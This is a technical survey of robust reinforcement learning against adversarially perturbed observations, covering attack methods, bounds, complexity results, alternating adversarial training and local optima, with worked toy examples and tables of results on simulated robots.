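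When rewards are never negative and the values start at 0, the sweeps approach the robust return from below, so stopping early understates it. If the search for an attack stops early, the return under that attack overstates the robust return. For example, the adversary from the first sweep always shows the bend, so the car drives slowly for ever and earns 20.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues solved the adversary's MDP for an agent in a grid with one target and several traps. The agent received 1 for reaching the target and −1 each time it entered a trap. The adversary could show the agent a cell next to its true one. The agent reached the target when its observations were true, but the strongest adversary made it enter a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the resulting return as minus infinity, which is the sum without discounting. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the return cannot fall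 below −10. The agent used an exact table of actions, so the weakness came from the policy itself rather than from a neural network's errors.

### Searching the ball with gradients

A sweep needs a list of all states and, for each state, a list of allowed observations. The state of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, consists of 17 numbers. Even with ten possible values for each number, the list of states would have 10¹⁷ entries. For such tasks, researchers give up on finding the exact minimum and search B(s) using the gradient of the policy network, which gives the direction in which a small change to the observation has the most effect.

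The simplest search, used by Huang and colleagues, computes one gradient and shifts every coordinate of the observation by the full budget ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Projected gradient search takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the observation back to the nearest point in the ball whenever it leaves.

More search steps do not guarantee finding the worst observation, because a network's output can have many separate peaks within the ball. Suppose shifting a car's reported position to the left changes its steering by at most 2 degrees, while shifting it to the right has no effect until near the edge of the ball, where the steering changes by 20 degrees. A search that begins by moving left ends at the 2-degree peak. Restarting from several random points makes such a miss less likely but cannot rule it out.

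A further difficulty concerns the starting point. Many attacks and training penalties look for the observation that changes the action distribution most, and so they maximise

D(ŝ) = KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ)).

For a single Gaussian action with mean μ(ŝ) and fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions at s and ŝ is (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²), and its derivative with respect to ŝ is μ′(ŝ)(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ². The search starts at the true state, ŝ = s, where the divergence is at its minimum and the derivative is 0, so gradient ascent never moves.

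Zhang and colleagues' remedy in 2020 was Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step:

ŝ ← proj(ŝ + η∇D(ŝ) + √(2η/β) ξ).

Here η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, β controls the noise's strength, and proj moves the result back into B(s). (Their appendix prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would lead downhill.) They found ten steps sufficient, but the noise must be large enough. If μ(ŝ) = 2ŝ and σ = 1, the gradient is 4(ŝ − s), and each gradient step multiplies the distance from s by 1 + 4η. With η = 0.01, ten steps increase it by a factor of only 1.48. If the noise moves the observation a thousandth of the way to the edge of the ball, ten gradient steps leave it less than two thousandths of the way there.

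Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou also tried power iteration, which avoids this problem, in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026). Close to s, D is roughly ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the displacement and H is the matrix of D's second derivatives, so the gradient at δ is Hδ. Power iteration computes the gradient at a tiny random displacement, then jumps to the edge of the ball in the direction given by the gradient's signs. Multiplying by H favours the directions in which D grows fastest. In their tests, one iteration found larger changes in the action distribution than ten Langevin steps.

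### Bounding the ball from outside

Every search returns a single observation, and the change in behaviour there is a lower bound on the largest possible change. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound by propagating the whole ball of allowed observations through the network and computing a range guaranteed to contain every possible output.

The difficulty comes from the network's non-linear units. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. For an input x between −1 and 1, a small network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs |x|, which never exceeds 1. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks a separate range for each unit. Both units range from 0 to 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2, even though the two units cannot both be 1 for the same x.

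A linear relaxation keeps this link. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies on or below the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) lies on or below (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which is the exact maximum of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In larger networks, the straight lines usually leave some slack in every layer, and it accumulates.

Interval bounds take about twice as long to compute as running the network once, but Zhang and colleagues did not rely on them alone because other researchers had found training with such loose bounds unstable. Their combination of interval and linear bounds takes a few times as long as running the network, while the tightest relaxations can take several orders of magnitude longer. For the small networks common in robot control, the combination is fast enough to use at every training step. The same bounds can also be used to prove that no allowed alteration changes an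 action.

The true maximum of D lies between the search result and the relaxation bound. Andam and colleagues tracked both during training and found a very large gap between the value reached by ten Langevin steps and the relaxation bound. Part of the gap came from the search, since power iteration found higher values, but the rest could be due to looseness in the relaxation bound.

Even finding the exact maximum of D would not solve the inner problem, because D measures how much the agent's behaviour changes in one state, while the inner problem concerns the return over the whole run.

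### Attacks that plan one step at a time

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, maximises D in every state with Langevin steps. It needs only the policy network. In the car example, it would always show the wrong state, because that changes the action. On the open road it makes the car drive slowly, so a car that starts there never reaches the bend and earns 20, more than the robust return of 5.7.

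Critic-based attacks use an estimate of Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They look for the altered observation ŝ that makes the policy π choose the action with the lowest value in the true state s, and so minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)). An earlier version followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which treats the altered observation as the true state. Zhang and colleagues corrected this and found the corrected attack more successful.

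Some training methods learn only the value function V, and adversaries attack the resulting agents by searching for an observation ŝ with a low V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the return from actually being in ŝ, whereas the adversary should minimise the return from being in s and acting as if in ŝ. The car's natural return is slightly lower in the bend than on the open road, so this adversary always shows it the bend, and the car drives slowly and safely everywhere.

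Even an exact natural Q does not give the strongest adversary. On the open road, the car's natural Q is 25.3 for driving fast and 24.7 for driving slowly, so the attack shows the car the bend and again leaves it with a return of 20. The attack is weak because the natural Q is computed as if observations were true from the next step on, and a car that sees the bend correctly is in no danger there. Computing Q under the attack itself gives a return of 3 from the bend, so driving fast on the open road is worth only 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, and the adversary's best choice becomes showing the car the open road. Alternating between evaluating the attack and improving it in this way is policy iteration, applied to the adversary's MDP.

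The first step of a critic-based attack may also follow errors in the critic more than real differences in value. A well-trained agent's action already nearly maximises Q, so unless that action is at the limit of its range, the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to ŝ is close to zero at ŝ = s.

The robust Sarsa (RS) attack reduces these errors. It holds the policy fixed, records runs, and trains a new critic on them with Sarsa, a standard method for learning Q from the actions a policy takes. The attacker therefore doesn't need the critic from the agent's training. An added penalty keeps the new critic's output stable when the action changes slightly, because erratic changes would give the attack useless directions. But this critic still estimates returns under true observations, so the flaw shown in the example remains.

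### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Because the adversary faces an MDP (Lemma 1), one can attack more directly by training it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021, in an attack now called SA-RL. A second neural network receives the true state and outputs a shift of the agent's observation, limited so that the shifted observation stays within B(s). Training rewards this network for the agent's losses. The adversary can learn to let the agent collect a good reward now in order to cause a disaster later, as the strongest adversary does on the open road. The attack doesn't need the gradients of the agent's network, because the agent is part of the adversary's environment.

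The trained adversaries did much more damage than earlier attacks. Against Ant and HalfCheetah agents, the RS attack made the robots stop and cut their return to less than a tenth of the natural return. The trained adversaries made them run backwards and earn large negative returns. Zhang and colleagues still put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing these adversaries, because a network trained by gradient steps may not reach the best policy of its MDP.

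SA-RL has to learn one output for every coordinate of the observation, 111 of them for Ant. PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) splits the attack into two steps, as Andam and colleagues explain. A trained network chooses the worst action the agent could take now, and a gradient step then looks for an allowed observation that leads the agent to take an action close to it. The network needs only as many outputs as the robot has controls. However, the gradient step can fail, and the agent then takes a different action from the one the network chose.

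An attacker who does have the agent's network can also compute how the return depends on each alteration. Write δ for the shift in state s. Li and colleagues derived the formula

∂V/∂δ = d(s)/(1 − γ) · E_a[ Q(s, a) ∇_δ log π(a | s + δ) ],

where the expectation is over the actions that the agent takes on seeing s + δ, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the attacked agent spends in s. Q is the action value under the attack, which is the quantity missing from critic-based attacks. The formula still gives only a local direction, and the attacker must estimate Q again as the attack changes.

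### Attack error

The attack error is the return under the attack found minus the true robust return. It is never negative, because the true robust return is the lowest expected return that any adversary within B(s) can cause. A weak attack therefore makes the agent look more robust than it is. Li and colleagues measured the returns of four agents with ordinary training, one for each robot, under six attacks.

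| Robot | Natural return | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The Hopper agent keeps two thirds of its return under the critic attack but less than 3% under SA-RL, so testing it only with the critic attack would make it look much more robust than it is. Apart from sampling error, its robust return is at most 79, so the attack error is at least 1,956 for the critic attack, 1,684 for MAD and 677 for RS. The attack error of SA-RL is unknown because a stronger adversary may exist. For Walker2d, MAD reduces the return by 3% and PA-AD reduces it by 93%.

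An attack can even do less damage than leaving every observation unchanged. Li and colleagues also tested a Hopper agent trained with worst-case policy optimisation, whose natural return was 2,101 and whose return under the critic attack was 3,156.

No attack is always the strongest. SA-RL did the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did the most on Walker2d and Ant. Simpler attacks sometimes beat both. Andam and colleagues tested a Walker2d agent that had trained in alternation with a learned adversary of the PA-AD type. Its lowest return was 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,736 under PA-AD, but 1,624 under RS. By Lemma 1, the strongest adversary is a policy in SA-RL's adversary MDP, yet the agent's return under the best of 600 trained SA-RL attackers was at least about 3,000 higher than it would be under that adversary.

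The strength of a trained adversary also depends on its learning rates and other settings. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six types of robustly trained agent, and picked the strongest 5% for each type. These sets overlapped little, so settings that work well against one agent often work poorly against another. Reusing an attack tuned on an older agent can therefore make a new training method look better than it is. In total, the study used 2,328 trained attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. This took about 8,300 processor hours per robot for the six types of agent.

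Averaging returns over many attacks also hides how an agent performs against the strongest one. In one comparison of five agents, the mean and median over the 432 PA-AD attacks both favoured an agent that failed catastrophically under the strongest attack over the agent with the best worst-case return. Since the robust return is a minimum, the lowest return found is the closest estimate of it, provided that each attack runs for enough episodes to limit the effect of chance. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack.

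### A fault in a widely copied Langevin step

Implementation errors can add to the attack error without anyone noticing. Based on their reading of the code released with the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, Andam and colleagues report that its Langevin step is faulty and that most later code bases inherited the fault because they build on that code. Their account suggests that the code multiplies the noise by the step size η one time too many.

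The fault would matter most early in training, because the budget ε starts at 0 and grows slowly. The step size η is ε divided by the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps, η is 0.0001, so an extra factor of η makes the noise 10,000 times too small. The search then barely leaves the true state, where the gradient of D is zero, and finds almost no change in the agent's behaviour.

With this fault, agents trained with a penalty on D would have received a weaker penalty than the papers describe. Their published scores are still correct for those agents, but a correct implementation might have scored higher. The fault could also weaken the MAD attack and make agents look more robust than they are. That effect should be small where researchers report an agent's lowest score across several attacks, because RS, SA-RL and PA-AD do not need the Langevin search. In Li and colleagues' results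 for ordinary agents, MAD was not the most damaging attack on any of the four robots.

The original results suggest that the fault did not stop training from working. Zhang and colleagues trained some agents with Langevin steps and others with convex relaxation, which the fault cannot affect. Under attack, the lowest returns of the Langevin agents were 1,403 for Hopper, 2,468 for Walker2d and 6,074 for Humanoid. Those of the convex-relaxation agents were 1,224, 2,076 and 4,690, and those of ordinary agents were 734, 914 and 884. If the search had never left the true state, the penalty would have been zero and the Langevin agents would have done no better than the ordinary ones.

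In the pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues published for MAD, each step of the search adds noise to the gradient and keeps only the sign of the sum. Every coordinate then moves by the full step size, however small the noise is, so the search leaves the true state at once. Andam and colleagues describe a step without this sign rule, but they did not measure the effect directly by repeating the published experiments with a corrected step.

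## The outer problem: choosing a policy that the adversary will answer

The inner problem takes the policy as given. In the outer problem the designer chooses the policy, and the adversary then answers it. If the agent starts in state s with probability ρ(s), the outer problem is

max over π of min over ν of Σ_s ρ(s) V_{π∘ν}(s),

where V_{π∘ν}(s) is the return from s when π acts on the states that ν shows. This is the goal of being best on average over the starting states, except that the minimum now stands outside the sum. Han and colleagues proved that moving it makes no difference (Theorem 4.10). In general, the minimum of a sum can exceed the sum of the minima, because a single adversary has to serve for every starting state. In an SA-MDP one adversary is the strongest from all of them, so the two are equal.

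Li and colleagues write the problem in a more general, bi-level form:

max over θ of V(π_θ ∘ ν_θ), where ν_θ is the adversary that maximises G(π_θ, ν).

Here V is the average return over the starting states, and G is the adversary's objective. If G is the negative of the agent's return, the problem is the max-min problem above. If the adversary always leaves the observation unchanged, the problem is ordinary training.

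An adversary may also have a goal other than minimizing the agent's reward. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker have its own reward, for example 1 for every step on which the agent takes an action the attacker wants. Several attacks may then be equally good for the attacker but harm the agent to different degrees, and McMahan and colleagues score the policy by the most harmful of them.

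### Who moves first

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who knows it responds. McMahan and colleagues give two reasons for making the agent the leader. If a policy is designed against one known attack, the attacker can switch to a new one. An attacker could even announce a false attack so that the designer chooses a policy that the real attack exploits.

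The result depends on whether the policy or the adversary is chosen first. Suppose a dial points to 1, 2 or 3, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing the button with the same number and 0 for pressing any other. After each press, the dial jumps to a random position. The adversary can show the agent either the true position or the next one round the dial (2 for 1, 3 for 2, and 1 for 3). The discount factor is 0.9, so an agent that is always right earns a total discounted reward of 10.

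If the agent commits to a policy first, the best robust return is 5. When the agent sees 2, the dial points to 1 or 2. Pressing buttons 1 and 2 with probability ½ each makes the agent right half the time, whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that shows the true position with probability ½ makes the two possible positions equally likely.

Swapping max and min, so that a deterministic adversary commits first, raises the agent's value from 5 to 6.67. The adversary can make two positions look alike, for example by showing 2 for both 1 and 2. It must then show 3 or 1 when the dial points to 3, and either one reveals the position. The agent can therefore be right in that position and in one of the other two.

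In this game, an adversary that commits first can also hold the agent to 5 by randomizing. Randomizing can help the adversary when the agent sees its rule before responding, but it doesn't help when the adversary moves second.

Random adversaries do not always close the gap. In a version of the game where the dial stays where it is, a wrong press ends the run, and each starting position is equally likely, an agent that is right with probability m at each press earns m/(1 − 0.9m). This is 10 for m = 1 but 0.91 for m = ½, so randomizing between two buttons is a poor choice. The best memoryless policy always presses the same button, which earns 10 in a third of the runs and 0 in the rest, or 3.33 on average.

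If the adversary commits first, its best rule is to show the true position half the time. The agent can answer by pressing 1 when it sees 1 or 2, and 3 when it sees 3. It earns 10 when the dial points to 1, 0.91 when it points to 3, and nothing when it points to 2, for an average of 3.64. The standard theorem for swapping max and min requires the return to be a concave function of the agent's choice, but the return of a memoryless policy over several steps is generally not concave.

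### Why one cannot optimise each state separately

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman optimality equation finds the best policy one state at a time:

V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The obvious extension to an SA-MDP lets the adversary respond within each state:

V(s) = max over π of min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Han and colleagues proved that an equation of this kind for teams of agents has exactly one solution (Theorem 4.5), but they found that the policies that solve it in different states can conflict.

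For a single agent, the solution is the optimal value of the ordinary MDP, without an adversary. The equation allows a different π for each state s, so π can be a policy that plays the best action for s on every observation, and the adversary's choice of ŝ then makes no difference. In the first dial game, the equation uses the policy "always press 1" for position 1 and "always press 2" for position 2, and the solution is 10 everywhere. No single policy achieves this against the adversary, and the best robust return is 5.

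The agent uses the same rule π(· | ŝ) in every true state where the adversary shows ŝ. This can link states that the adversary could never confuse directly. If a car's receiver can err by up to 1 metre, the adversary can report 11 metres when the car is at 10 or 12, and 13 metres when it is at 12 or 14. Both reports are possible at 12, so the best response to 11 depends on the response to 13, and so on along the road.

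For the same reason, the usual method of improving a policy one state at a time is no longer guaranteed to improve it. Changing the policy's response to one observation may help in one true state but do harm in another. It may also achieve nothing, because the adversary can show a different observation instead.

In a rectangular robust MDP, where each state s has its own independent set P(s) of possible transition probabilities, the corresponding equation

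V(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over p ∈ P(s) of Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

has maximisers that fit together into one policy, because the agent sees the true state, and repeated sweeps find it. If one unknown friction coefficient applied to the whole road, the worst case for one state would restrict the worst case for the others, and the equation could give the wrong value.

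### Why the outer problem is NP-hard

Some SA-MDPs contain a problem known to be hard. Suppose a robot's sensor can confuse any two rooms on the same floor, but never rooms on different floors. Each room's perturbation set then contains all the rooms on its floor, so the sets divide the states into separate groups.

For any distribution of starting states, some best policy then acts the same way in every room on the same floor. To see why, take any policy π and pick one room on each floor. The adversary can show the robot that room wherever it is on the floor, so the robot acts everywhere on the floor as π acts in that room. Let π′ be the policy that acts this way without an adversary. The robust return of π is at most its return under this adversary, which equals the natural return of π′. Since π′ treats all rooms on a floor alike, the adversary cannot affect it, and its robust return equals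 its natural return. So π′ is at least as good as π.

The outer problem is now to choose one action distribution per floor to maximise the natural return. This is the same as finding the best memoryless policy in a POMDP where the robot observes its floor but not its room. Conversely, any POMDP in which the state fully determines the observation becomes an SA-MDP of this type if B(s) contains all states that produce the same observation as s. An algorithm that solved the outer problem for every SA-MDP would therefore solve all of these POMDPs too.

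In SA-MDPs of this type, the order of moves makes no difference. An adversary that always shows the same room on each floor holds the agent to the same return even if it commits first. The gap is possible in the dial games because their perturbation sets overlap without forming groups.

The difficulty remains even when the adversary is limited to a ball. If states in the same cluster are at most ε apart and states in different clusters are more than ε apart, balls of radius ε produce exactly such groups.

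A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems, including many for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input size. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that it is NP-hard to find even the best "blind" controller, which draws its actions from one fixed distribution whatever it observes. By the argument above, finding the best blind controller is the outer problem when the adversary may show any state in place of any other, as in the three-state example. That example was easy because it had only two actions, so there was only one probability to choose.

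The search is still hard if we consider only deterministic policies. The same paper lists finding the best deterministic memoryless policy as NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but we can check a proposed solution quickly. With 50 groups and four actions, there are 4⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. Random policies may do better than all of them, but the paper shows that searching over random policies is also at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem nobody has proved to be in NP.

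Giving the agent memory makes the computation harder still. According to *My Brain is Full* (2013), finding the best policy with unlimited memory in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard for runs of limited length, and PSPACE-hard problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. For endless runs, no algorithm can solve the problem in general. The complexity results for memoryless policies also apply to policies with limited memory.

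NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm that solves every SA-MDP, unless every problem in NP also has a fast algorithm. A particular SA-MDP may still be easy. In an intrinsic SA-MDP, for example, solving the ordinary MDP gives the best robust policy.

### Attacking is easier than defending

McMahan and colleagues compare the two levels. Their attacker may alter the true state, the observation, the action or the reward, and they split each time step into four parts so that it can make these changes in turn. For a fixed policy, the attacker faces an MDP whose size is at most polynomial in the sizes of the original problem and the policy, so it can compute the best attack in polynomial time (Proposition 2).

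The defender's problem is NP-hard if the attacker can alter observations, even if neither side has memory and the defender would accept a policy within a fixed tolerance of the best (Proposition 5). A defender facing one fixed attack must solve a POMDP, and the proof relies on this and on earlier work on how hard POMDPs are to solve approximately. The proposition's model includes these hard POMDPs because it allows incomplete observations even without an attacker. In the usual SA-MDP, the agent sees the true state when the adversary does nothing, but the argument about groups shows that finding the best policy exactly is still NP-hard.

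Without attacks on observations, the defender's problem becomes easy again. If the agent always sees the true state and the attacker opposes it, the defender can compute a best memoryless policy in polynomial time (Proposition 6). For runs of limited length, this is possible even if the attacker has other aims (Theorem 2). The method works backwards from the last step. In each state, it computes how the attacker would respond to each action, chooses the action with the best result for the defender, and uses that result as the state's value when evaluating the step before. Both results also assume either a finite set of possible rewards or no attacks on rewards. The defender can compute the best response to an attacker who replaces the agent's actions, even though such an attacker may do more damage than one who alters observations.

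McMahan and colleagues illustrate both problems on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava, and a run lasts 20 steps. Without an attacker, the best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two regions at opposite corners, and this policy's path crosses one of them. An optimal attack on the agent's observations lowers the return to −100, and an optimal attack on its actions lowers it to −160. With the defence, the agent takes a path between the two regions and still earns 3.

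In SA-MDP terms, B(s) = {s} outside the two regions, so the agent can escape the attack by avoiding the states where the adversary has a choice. Avoiding them can help wherever sensors are reliable in some places and not in others, but not in the standard robot tests, where the adversary has the same budget in every state.

### Alternating training

Exact solutions are infeasible for large tasks, so in 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains the agent and the adversary in turns. The agent collects a batch of runs against the current adversary and updates its policy. The adversary, a network trained as in SA-RL, then collects a batch against the updated agent and updates its rule for altering observations. In the experiments, each side made one update per turn.

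Both updates use PPO, a common policy-gradient method. The agent has to learn from the observations the adversary showed it. Zhang and colleagues also tried training the agent's policy and value estimates on the true states, but got worse results.

When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, where memory can help, so Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with an LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier observations. They trained 21 agents for each combination of robot and method, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's natural return, followed by its lowest return under six types of attack, which included hundreds of separate adversaries.

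| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Against a critic-based attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Penalty on changes in behaviour | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Alternating | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
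| Ordinary, with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Alternating, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

For agents without memory, alternating training raised the lowest return on all four robots compared with ordinary training, but lowered the natural return. The penalty, which discourages the policy from acting differently on nearby observations, did better under attack than alternating training on every robot, including Hopper (1,076 against 976) and Walker2d (2,908 against 2,213). Zhang and colleagues write that alternating training without memory beats the penalty on those two robots, which contradicts their own results. It does so only when the agent has memory.

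Memory alone did little for robustness, and it lowered the lowest return on HalfCheetah. Combining alternating training, memory and the penalty gave the best lowest return on every robot. The penalty helped most on Ant, where it raised the lowest return from 716 to 3,765, and made almost no difference on Walker2d.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods address different weaknesses. The penalty makes the neural network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while the learned adversary exposes situations in which the policy itself is a bad choice. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The results also predate the PA-AD attack, so the true robust returns may be well below these figures.

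### Why taking turns can fail

According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against attacks that are too weak produces little robustness, while attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. The critic-based attack is an example of the first problem. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained against it were less robust than agents given ordinary training.

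The second problem arises easily in the dial game where a wrong press ends the run. Suppose the agent almost always presses the number it sees, and the adversary always shows the next number. Almost every recorded run then ends after one press with a reward of 0, so policy-gradient training has hardly any successes to reinforce.

Taking turns can also lead to a cycle, even if each side responds perfectly. Suppose the agent in the first dial game starts by pressing the number it sees. The adversary's best answer is to show the next number every time, which lowers the return to 0. The agent's best answer is to press the number before the one it sees, which raises the return to 10. The adversary then goes back to showing the true position, the return drops to 0 again, and the agent goes back to its first policy. The return alternates between 0 and 10 forever, and the agent never finds the random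 policy that guarantees a return of 5.

Small gradient steps don't necessarily solve this. Take the car that must steer towards the middle of its lane. Let p be the probability that it steers correctly for the position it observes, and q the probability that the adversary swaps the two positions. The expected reward per step is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = ½ − 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

The best robust choice is p = ½. When p is above ½, the adversary gains by raising q. Once q passes ½, the agent gains by lowering p. Once p falls below ½, the adversary gains by lowering q, and so on. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, their squared distance from p = q = ½ grows by a factor of 1 + 4η² each step until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If they take turns with small steps, they circle the point without approaching it.

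The circling stops if the adversary learns much faster than the agent. When p is above ½, q rises to 1 before p has changed much, and the agent's reward is 1 − p. When p is below ½, q falls to 0, and the reward is p. In both cases the agent can increase its reward only by moving p towards ½, because it is now improving its robust return rather than its return under an outdated attack.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, turned this idea into a method in which the two sides learn on separate timescales. They report that simultaneous and alternating training can both fail to converge, and they prove that their method converges to the most robust policy at a polynomial rate, even though the return is neither convex nor concave in the two policies. In tests on a simplified form of poker and on simulated sumo wrestling, the method was more stable than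 training both sides on a single timescale and produced agents that were harder to exploit.

Liu and colleagues' proof concerns a different kind of adversary, which controls a second agent in a Markov game, fully or only some of the time. The defending agent always sees the true state, so it can choose its actions separately for each state, which an agent in an SA-MDP cannot do. A method with a similar guarantee for every SA-MDP and polynomial-time steps would solve an NP-hard problem. Li and colleagues' convergence theorem for worst-case policy optimisation accordingly guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help but a very different policy may be much better.

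## Local optima: where gradient training stops

A local optimum is a stationary point where every small change to the policy lowers its return. In an SA-MDP, the adversary can create local optima that do not exist in ordinary training on the same task.

### A trap with three states

Suppose an agent starts in state X, Y_A or Y_B with equal chance. In X, action A leads to Y_A and action B leads to Y_B, and neither earns anything. In Y_A, A earns 10 and B earns nothing. In Y_B, B earns 6 and A earns nothing. The run ends after the action in Y_A or Y_B, so it needs no discounting. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of any other.

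| Policy | Natural return from X | From Y_A | From Y_B | Average natural return | Average robust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in X and Y_A, B in Y_B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8.67 | 0 |
| Always A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| A with probability ½ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A with probability ¼ | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Always B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Take first the policies that ignore the observation and play A with probability p. The adversary cannot affect them. From X, such a policy earns 10 if it plays A twice and 6 if it plays B twice, so its average return is

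J(p) = ⅓ [10p² + 6(1 − p)² + 10p + 6(1 − p)] = (16p² − 8p + 12)/3.

The slope of J is (32p − 8)/3, which is negative below p = ¼ and positive above it. Gradient training that starts below ¼ therefore ends at "always B" with a return of 4, and training that starts above ¼ ends at "always A" with 6.67.

"Always B" remains a local optimum even when the policy can respond to the observation. Suppose a policy plays A with probability p after one of the three observations. The adversary can show that observation at every step, so the policy's robust return is at most J(p), which is below 4, the return of "always B", whenever p lies between 0 and ½. Any small change to "always B" makes at least one of the three probabilities slightly positive, and so lowers the robust return. The same argument shows that no policy has a higher average robust return than J(1) = 6.67. "Always A" is therefore the best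 policy on average, and Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Training that ends at "always B" has an optimality gap of 2.67.

To get from "always B" to any policy with a robust return above 4, all three probabilities must rise from 0 to more than ½. Each passes ¼ on the way, where the robust return is at most 3.67, so a method that accepts only improvements cannot reach such a policy from "always B".

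Without the adversary, gradient ascent does escape the policy that always plays B. Suppose the policy is a table with a separate probability of A for each state, all starting at 0. Raising the probability in Y_A immediately improves the return, because a third of the runs start there. In X, A is initially worse than B, so its probability stays at 0. Once the agent plays A in Y_A with probability above 0.6, going to Y_A is worth more than the 6 available in Y_B, and the probability of A in X also starts to rise. In Y_B the agent keeps playing B. The return climbs from 4 to the maximum of 8.67 without ever falling.

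The adversary blocks the first of these steps. The agent cannot start playing A only in Y_A, because the adversary can show it the same observation in X and Y_B as in Y_A.

An adversary does not always create a suboptimal local optimum. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example with equally likely starting states, the average return of a policy that ignores its observations rises steadily with the probability of choosing A1, so training reaches the best policy from any initial probability.

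Where traps exist, their number can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Suppose a task contains 20 separate copies of the X/Y problem, and the adversary can confuse states within a copy but not between copies. Each copy has a good and a poor end point, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and only one of them is the best policy. If each copy's starting probability is uniform between 0 and 1, a training run avoids every trap with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so restarting from a new random policy works poorly here, although it works well for a single copy. These copies are easy to solve separately, but the outer problem is NP-hard in general.

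### Why ordinary training has no such trap

The escape in the X/Y example is an instance of a general result. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies policies stored as tables, including softmax tables, in which each state and action has a weight θ(s, a) and the probability of an action is proportional to e^θ(s, a). The gradient of the return is then

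∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time spent in s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in s. If every state can be a starting state, d(s) is positive everywhere, and softmax keeps every π(a | s) positive. The gradient can then be zero only if all advantages are zero, which means that no action in any state would improve the return. Such a policy is optimal.

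The probability of a good action could still shrink towards 0, which would also shrink the gradient and leave training moving slowly towards a poor deterministic policy. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this does not happen with exact gradients and suitable step sizes. The return then converges to the highest possible value, even though it is not a concave function of the weights. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei and colleagues, 2020) adds that the shortfall after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) gives a convergence theorem that also covers tables of probabilities like the one in the X/Y example. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such tables need an extra projection step to keep the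 probabilities valid, which fits poorly with neural networks.

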